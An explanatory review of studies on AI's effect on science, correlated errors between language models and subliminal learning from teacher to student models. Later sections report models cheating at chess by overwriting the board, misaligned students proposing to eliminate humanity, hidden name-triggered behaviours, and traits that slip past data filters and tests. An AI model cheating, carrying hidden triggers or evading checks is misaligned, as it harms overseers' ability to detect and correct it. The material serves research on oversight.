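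Two studies of the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found little sign that research had narrowed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers differed, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but had been falling steadily since well before 2022. Measured diversity also fell sharply in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of that drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles. Two random papers share so little vocabulary that this measure could miss a modest shift.

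*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Zheng and colleagues also found that scientists who published outside their main field were spreading more evenly across other fields, and that papers had become less concentrated in a few topics. If scientists had all moved into the same few fields, science as a whole could have narrowed even as individuals branched out.

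*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also finds that papers that use AI are more novel on average. None of these findings shows that AI caused the differences. Scientists whose recent papers read as if AI had helped to write them were already more exploratory before 2022, although the gap widened afterwards. Adventurous people may be quicker to take up new tools. Similarly, the scientists in Hao and colleagues' sample who already worked on popular, data-rich topics may have been more likely to adopt AI.

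The way a study dates a scientist's first use of AI can distort its estimate of AI's effect on output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted a scientist as an AI user from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts, and reported a large rise in output from then on. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method produces an apparent rise even if AI has no effect. A detector has more chances to flag a scientist in a month with many papers, so the months before the first flag tend to have fewer. The same pattern appeared when papers were flagged at random and when the data came from before ChatGPT existed. A reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), defends the link, but an association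 would not establish what caused the rise.

To separate the effects of a shared AI adviser from existing differences between scientists who choose to use one and those who don't, someone would have to randomly assign scientists to use a shared adviser, different advisers or none. Publication records can't show which questions scientists would have asked without AI.

### Whether models cite the same papers

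Citations are easier to study in controlled experiments, because experimenters can give people and models the same choice. Outside such experiments, AI users don't seem to cite only famous work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users' references were 4.3% less highly cited than other authors' references on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and 0.8% less on the biology server bioRxiv. They found no clear difference on SSRN, which is mainly for social science.

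Models that choose citations on their own choose differently from researchers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps with real papers. The models chose older papers than the original authors had, and these were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited. Of the sentences the models wrote, 11% to 17% contrasted the cited work with the paper's own or disagreed with it, compared with 19% in the originals. But the models chose work by people further from the authors' circle of collaborators. The models had to answer from memory, and every test paper had appeared after their training data ended, which probably explains part of the preference for older work. A scientist who uses a search tool and discards poor suggestions could end up with a quite different list.

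In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed as much of the influence of fame and memory as they could. They collected 120 real papers on training a small model to imitate a larger one, then gave 120 writing tasks to each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each task, the model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors and dates were false and there were no citation counts.

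The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model. If the models had chosen at random, the top 12 would have received 15.6%. Each model also had between two and 20 papers that it never cited, although it had seen each paper about 30 times. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same one, with the correlation between two models' preferences averaging between 0.63 and 0.70 across companies and between 0.77 and 0.83 within them. Alemohammad and colleagues retested one model after other models had reworded the titles and abstracts. Its preferences hardly changed, so they seem to depend on what a paper is about. The models favoured papers on general methods and theory over applied work.

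Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance. One of the eight did 41 of the tasks, so this is limited evidence about experts in general. The comparison also doesn't prove that the models chose badly, because nobody knows which papers deserved to be cited. Without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism.

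Alemohammad and colleagues then tested whether a mixture of models would solve the problem. They measured excess overlap, which is how much more the reference lists overlapped than chance would predict. Spreading the tasks evenly over all eleven models removed only 28% of the average model's excess overlap. The best mixture, which used only the three models with the weakest favouritism, removed about 45%. The best of these three alone removed about 40%, so most of the improvement came from choosing a model with weaker favouritism rather than from mixing models.

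## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies favoured many of the same papers when they chose what to cite. If they also tend to make the same mistakes, a laboratory gains less by using a competitor's model to check its work. Researchers have mostly studied shared mistakes with exam questions, where a known answer makes it easy to see when two models are both wrong.

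### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree mainly because both are right, so a useful measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. An older measure, error consistency, does this but treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the models' confidence.

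On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew one according to its probabilities. To calculate it, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is c_obs. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)u,

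where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The last term, u, is the chance that two randomly picked wrong options are the same, which is 1/3 for questions with four options. Then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence, and each is right on 80. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on eight of those 10. Observed agreement is 0.78 and chance agreement is 0.653, so CAPA is 0.37. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 10, CAPA would be 0.13. Error consistency would be 0.38 in both cases. Two models that were each right on only 50 questions but also gave the same answer on 78 would have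 a CAPA of 0.67.

CAPA assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, so one especially tempting wrong option can raise the score of two otherwise unrelated models. Tieman and Markou (2026) add in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that CAPA also counts agreement on right answers. But someone who adds a second model as a safeguard cares mainly about what it does when the first one fails.

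### Judges, supervisors and capable models

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study judge models. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in 14 subjects, in their own words. Nine judges then marked the answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

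Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked its small relative Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the small Qwen had scored 41% and Llama 51%. A judge without an answer key can rely only on its own knowledge, so it will tend to approve any mistake it would have made itself. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for its relatives, and it can also benefit models from other companies.

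In the second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the same problem that Anthropic gave its nine Claude agents. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger student gained more when its supervisor was less similar to it (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between student and supervisor, and the correlation shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for those differences.

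On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, their supervisors scored 79.2%, and the trained students reached 82.5%. A student can outperform its supervisor because training brings out knowledge it already partly has. But it also gains knowledge that only the supervisor had. Goel and colleagues trained other copies of the students on the correct answers. Of the test questions that these copies still got wrong but the supervisor got right, the students trained by the supervisor answered 42% correctly. A supervisor with no knowledge beyond its student's could not provide this second kind of gain.

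Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain it, because mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

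All three results are correlations. To show that similarity causes biased judging or smaller gains, someone would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The models studied were also much weaker than those that now do research.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covers more than 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guesses among them would agree 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average,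 compared with 13% for random guesses.

These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. They don't account for how often both are wrong, so they are not the error correlation ρ. Two models could agree every time both are wrong, even if that rarely happens.

Models that shared a developer or base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but the size of the effect depended on the leaderboard. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 5 points more than two average models. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and the same difference in accuracy added 13.5. So on Helm, two models with this higher accuracy from different developers would typically share more of their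 wrong answers than two models of average accuracy from the same developer.

Models from different developers can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Agreement this close suggests an undisclosed link or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

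Kim and colleagues also tested the practical effects of shared errors. When they judged other models using one model's answers as the answer key, models weaker than the judge looked better than they were, especially those related to it, and stronger models looked worse. They then had 20 models rate real CVs for real jobs and simulated a market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and accurate models should agree in ranking them low.

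When the simulated firms could each hire only one person, they did worst if they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest. They did best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy more than made up for the loss of variety.

### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

The 60% figure could arise without any special similarity between models. If about three-quarters of the wrong answers to each Helm question went to one tempting option, two models that both got a question wrong would choose the same wrong option about 59% of the time, even if they chose independently. Tempting options seem common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions,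 compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

A laboratory has to worry about mistakes that are easy to make, whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether a checker from another model family will help. If almost any reasoner is prone to a mistake, that checker will often make it too. If the mistake comes from one developer's training data, a checker from another developer may not make it.

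Tieman and Markou tried to correct for the fact that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match, then subtracted this expected agreement from the pair's actual agreement. Across ten benchmarks, an excess of about 0.14 remained, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Their correction uses each model's overall error rate, not the difficulty of each question, so part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for all models.

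The excess was about the same whether or not two models tended to write things with similar meanings. It depended more on patterns in the order of the text, which Tieman and Markou measured by how much more a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. The excess was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar. This suggests a way to look for a less similar checker that takes little computation, although the link was modest, and Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether teams chosen this way do better.

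Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the claim that better models err more alike, because a wrong key marks down every model that knows the right answer. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have wrong keys, and two models make real errors independently on 3% of questions. Their measured error correlation will be about 0.39. If they make real errors on 30% of questions instead, the same wrong keys produce a correlation of only about 0.03. Measured correlation can therefore rise with accuracy even if the models' real errors stay independent.

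Some widely used tests have wrong answers in their answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes school mathematics problems whose answer keys treat percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that later benchmarks copy wrong labels from earlier ones. Models that appear to make the same mistake may therefore all have given the correct answer.

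Two checks suggest that errors in the answer key do not fully explain why models make the same mistakes, but neither is conclusive for the best models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities that nobody knows offhand, and found strongly correlated errors. They flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as suspect, and removing those questions changed the models' average error on a question by only about 5%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference labels raised the error correlation among ten judges only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, and at that accuracy wrong labels should make little difference. The paper's strongest judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, so a few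 wrong labels could account for much more of their correlation.

The way researchers run a test can also make different models' errors correlate. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one very small model. Researchers can detect such a preference by rotating the answer options.

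### Three companies' forecasts

Forecasting is closer to research than an exam is, because nobody can look up the answer when making the forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, leaving the outcomes out of the prompts. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, an average of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

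Some models may have memorized outcomes from their training data. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty, the average correlation was 0.78.

A surprising outcome gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) notes that some events forecast at 10% will still happen, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If two forecasters predict a long series of fair coin tosses, and each independently picks 40% or 60% at random as the probability of heads for each toss, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, because the toss itself accounts for nearly all of each error.

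More generally, let S be the variance that comes from unforeseeable outcomes and V the variance of each forecaster's own mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, the correlation between the forecasters' total errors is

S / (S + V).

Spiro's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate for the three models. Their Brier scores (average squared errors) were between 0.161 and 0.183. The variance of their errors was about 0.16 after subtracting each model's constant bias, which doesn't affect a correlation. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084. If nobody could have done much better than that, S is about 0.084, and three forecasters as inaccurate as these models would have an error correlation of about 0.5 even if their own mistakes were independent.

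That would account for about two-thirds of the 0.77. The avoidable parts of the models' errors would need a correlation of about 0.5 to produce the rest. But this estimate is fragile, because the models were given only a question and some background, while the crowd could follow the news, so more of each outcome may have been unforeseeable for the models. If S were 0.12, the avoidable parts would have a correlation of only about 0.1. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so they shared at least one real mistake that the correlation leaves out.

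Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for individual people, taken from earlier research. Those people were not forecasting these 568 questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. If S is 0.084, people with independent mistakes could have a correlation as low as 0.3 only if the variance of their errors were at least 0.28. Someone who answered 50% every time would do better, with a Brier score of 0.25. People's errors on these questions were therefore probably much more correlated than the range suggests. J. Scott Armstrong's review *Combining Forecasts* also finds that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly. A fair test would compare individual people and models on the same questions, with the same information.

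In the other two studies, Spiro looked for signs that AI had influenced people's forecasts. The first used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later predictions, but also towards the actual outcomes. After accounting for the movement towards outcomes, Spiro found no clear sign that AI had a separate effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

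The second compared biases by topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. If so, a human checker might share some of a model's biases. But the comparison covered just five topics, so a change this large could easily have arisen by chance.

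### Relatives and strangers among newer models

Several studies from 2026 compare models from the same family with models from different families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared three Gemini models with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of pairs of answers in which one answer was supposed to be better.

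| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Clones, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Agreement Overstates Evidence, judging answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Models from the same family were more alike than models from different families in three of the four comparisons, but only slightly in one of them. In the fourth, family made essentially no difference, and the GPT, Claude and Grok judges, from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56. Fortuna and Bertalanič also couldn't detect a difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the two different models with the most similar errors in its experiment were a Google Gemma model and an Alibaba Qwen model. Their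 errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

Some pairs of models can differ greatly from the average. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a Claude and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90. Those two were also the best performers, contrary to the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

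Differences in ability sometimes matter more than family. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the strongest judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much smaller open models. Wrong labels could explain part of this gap, because they affect strong judges much more consistently than weak ones. The weaker judges also made many more errors, so adding them to the panel provided more independent evidence but did not make its majority vote more accurate than the best three judges.

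The difference between copies of one model and different models is much larger. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. For Fortuna and Bertalanič, the figures were 0.91 and 0.59. The copies in their experiment didn't influence one another. The copies' answers to any given question scattered independently around the same typical answer, which was often far from the truth. All 15 models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a typical model repeated across its own answers.

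Suppose every model is wrong on 10% of questions. With Chen's correlations, when one model is wrong, another copy of it is also wrong 82% of the time, a different model from the same family 46% to 58% of the time, and a model from another family 44% to 51% of the time. A laboratory that replaces a copy with any other model of similar accuracy is therefore much less likely to miss an error. Choosing that model from another company reduces the chance only a little further, on average.

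However, a model family can include large and small models, several generations and sometimes different base models, so an average over the whole family may hide stronger correlations between some of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tested two judges trained from one Qwen model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. None of these comparisons isolates a model and its direct successor, the pair that matters most when one generation helps to check the next.

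They also don't measure errors in choosing an experiment or interpreting its results. The closest task is programming, for which Chen used 63 difficult problems with automatic tests. The average correlation among 18 models was only 0.27, yet all 18 failed the same five problems. The average can be low even when every model fails some of the same problems, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty would predict.

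Multiple-choice tests may also hide problems that every model gets wrong, because with enough models, one is likely to guess right. On a set of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same set and had five judge models grade the answers, every model failed on the same 10 questions. Research problems seldom come with a list of options, so mixing model families may leave more errors undetected in a laboratory than multiple-choice results suggest.

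## What a model passes on when it writes training data for its successor

Two models can share mistakes because they learned from similar public text. A model and its successor are often more closely connected, because the older one helps produce the newer one's training data.

A teacher model can write worked answers for the student to imitate, as DeepSeek's R1 did for several smaller models. It can label preferences by marking the better of two answers, and training makes the student more likely to give answers like the preferred one. It can also filter data, deciding what the student sees. People used to do most of this work, as Feng, Springer and colleagues point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). In another method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

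If a teacher model's worked answers use a wrong method, the student model may learn it, but a reader who knows the subject can find the mistake. A student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Their basic experiment has four steps:

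1. Instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Train another copy, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. Students trained on number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time, so training on number lists does not by itself explain the result. Teachers that wrote computer code instead of numbers also passed on their preferences.

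Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with negative associations from its lists. The student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

A teacher's numbers don't seem to transmit its traits to every model. A GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass its love of owls to a student from Alibaba's Qwen family, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026). The order of the numbers also seems to matter, since the effect shrank sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among a teacher's replies. Order may matter less in some models. In small models from the Pythia family, Tang, Anand and Paulo kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers and still got 40% to 92% of the effect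 (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the weights its teacher had just before acquiring the trait. These are usually the weights of a fully trained model.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows the idea. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number answer to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns to give the teacher's number answer, 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although it trained only on numbers.

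In a model from another family, the number answer might also be a + b, but the liking for owls might be a − b. The same training would leave that model's liking for owls at 0.

The general argument works the same way:

1. The teacher takes one small gradient step towards the trait, which changes its weights by Δ.
2. This changes its outputs on any chosen inputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each output.
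3. The student starts from the same weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by JΔ. A gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the step size.
4. The product of the teacher's change and the student's change is Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖². This is a positive number times a square, so it is never negative.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, it makes the student better at whatever the teacher's step was meant to improve, or at worst leaves the student unchanged in that respect. The proof holds for any inputs, so removing every mention of owls does not affect it. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, and the product can be positive, negative or zero.

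The theorem doesn't establish how much of a trait passes on, and it assumes a single small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned to recognise digits and had three spare outputs that its training ignored. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each training step that pointed towards recognising digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism causes the transfer in small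 networks.

But shared weights don't guarantee much transfer. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) taught a network to recognise digits and clothes, then trained a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. Students learned only from the teacher's answers about digits. Students with a standard design for image recognition inherited almost none of the confusion, while those with a simpler, narrow design inherited about 41% of it. In the two-weight model, the first result would be like a number answer that depends only on b, so changing a doesn't affect it.

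### What the student copies

In language models, the student seems to copy a shift in the teacher's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction to love an animal changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Adding the average change to a model without the instruction largely reproduced the preference. Students trained on the teacher's number lists learned a similar shift, and undoing it reduced the preference by more than half. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the preference.

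This may also explain why traits pass less easily between families. Models differ in how they represent the same concept, so a shift that helps one model predict its own number lists may not help another. Blank and colleagues found that applying a shift from a model called OLMo made lists by a Qwen teacher harder to predict.

Researchers dispute how easily this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adapters, which save computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a small set of adjustments. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and was strongest with adapters of intermediate size.

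But Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every adapter size. Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the most. With about 26,000 number lists, students named the teacher's favourite animal 87% of the time when trained with the smallest adapter and 3% when all their weights were trained. With 500,000 lists, the effect was strong with both methods. The original claim that adapters cause the effect was therefore wrong, though they greatly reduce the data needed to produce it. Developers often train on very large data sets, but these usually mix many sources, and the experiments don't show how much that would weaken the effect.

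### Skills, hidden rules and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, tested more complicated traits, always with a teacher and student from the same base model.

One teacher model learned to count letters in a string of words, then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27% to 60% accuracy at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95%. In a similar experiment, a student trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same instructions did not improve.

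Another teacher learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number lists, its student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. The student had partly learned both the behaviour and its hidden trigger, although neither appeared in the data.

The third case is closest to a problem that could affect research. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Students of teachers that were not steered to cheat tried in at most 7%. All the students learned from their teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote.

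Some skills needed this extra information. A student could partly learn to predict the outputs of a randomly generated neural network when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, but not when it trained only on the teacher's words. Students also scored well below their teachers on the tasks Dubiński and colleagues used to measure skill. The results show that complex traits can pass from teacher to student, but they don't show that this usually happens.

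### Teachers from other families

Tang and colleagues measured how much the connection between teacher and student matters. They used small models so that they could vary the random starting weights and the order of training data separately. They counted the students that had a stronger preference for the teacher's favored animal than every control student did, and measured how far these students exceeded their matched controls.

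| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer also occurred between different models, but it was usually much weaker. Even models that started from the same random weights had diverged during their main training, so they no longer met the theorem's condition. The largest effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after training so long that it also damaged the student's general use of language.

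The gap was much less clear when students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. Part of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even where the text mentioned no animals. Removing those names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

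Ordinary writing can also carry a trait from one model family to another. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher instructed to identify as another model, such as GPT. The researchers excluded all the names involved from the training data, but a student from Google's Gemma family still came to rank the assigned identity first in all five cases.

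In a related method called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. A judge model that knows the preference then removes answers with even subtle signs of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, sometimes even when they belong to a different model family. Feng and colleagues report that later analyses found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and models can often identify. Preferences therefore seem to pass to students by at least two routes. One depends on how a particular model works and is more effective between closely related models. The other depends on meaning that the filter missed, which any model could pick up.

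A model trained from a new base may therefore inherit less by the first route. Using another company's model as the teacher should also help, and students tend to gain more from dissimilar supervisors. But neither a new base nor an outside teacher rules out inheritance.

### Loss of variety over generations

Model collapse is a different problem, in which successive models lose variety. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, after training each generation of a model on text from the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and the text eventually became repetitive or meaningless.

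Suppose 1% of documents cover a rare topic, and each generation writes 100 documents for the next. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 covers the topic, in which case no later generation can learn about it. Larger data sets slow the loss, but errors in how each model represents the data can still build up.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this collapse depends on discarding the older data. They showed in a simple statistical model that errors keep growing if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but stay below a fixed limit if the output is added to the original human data and all earlier output. Their experiments with language models also avoided collapse when the data accumulated. A laboratory that keeps its human-written text can therefore avoid the extreme case.

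*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still treats collapse as a serious concern, but distinguishes it from subliminal learning. Collapse makes models worse over several generations, whereas subliminal learning can pass on a trait in a single generation, and that trait may be harmless and need not reduce performance. The review leaves open whether inherited traits survive several rounds of training. In AI research, collapse would mainly narrow the search for ideas, while an inherited trait could also weaken error detection.

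### What inspecting the data can miss

Subliminal learning shows that harmless-looking data can change a model's behaviour. Feng and colleagues found that the same data can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, so an inspector would need to know which training method the developer plans to use.

A filter can even introduce a trait just by selecting among existing texts. Feng and colleagues tested a method that starts with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, none written by the teacher. For each pair, a model calculates how many times more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one, with and without an instruction to love owls. The instruction might raise this ratio from 2 to 4, for example. Students trained on the pairs whose ratio rises most can develop a preference for owls.

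Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher model. They generated random numbers and made the training ignore some of them. The most effective numbers to ignore differed between models, even between models trained with the same recipe from different random seeds.

In both experiments, researchers selected data to produce a trait. It is an inference that an ordinary quality filter would pass on a trait nobody had noticed, but the filter's choices could carry the same kind of signal if the trait affects which examples it rates highly. A filter from the teacher's lineage seems particularly risky because it may share the trait, fail to recognise it as a fault and select data that strengthen it. If the student also has the same base model, it is the kind most likely to pick up the signal.

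Testing the student is a better check than reading its data, but it can also fail. Nief and colleagues trained one student with an introductory instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, about 98% of the time with that instruction and 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking student would have passed any test that contained no women's names. Students may also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for one trait may miss others.

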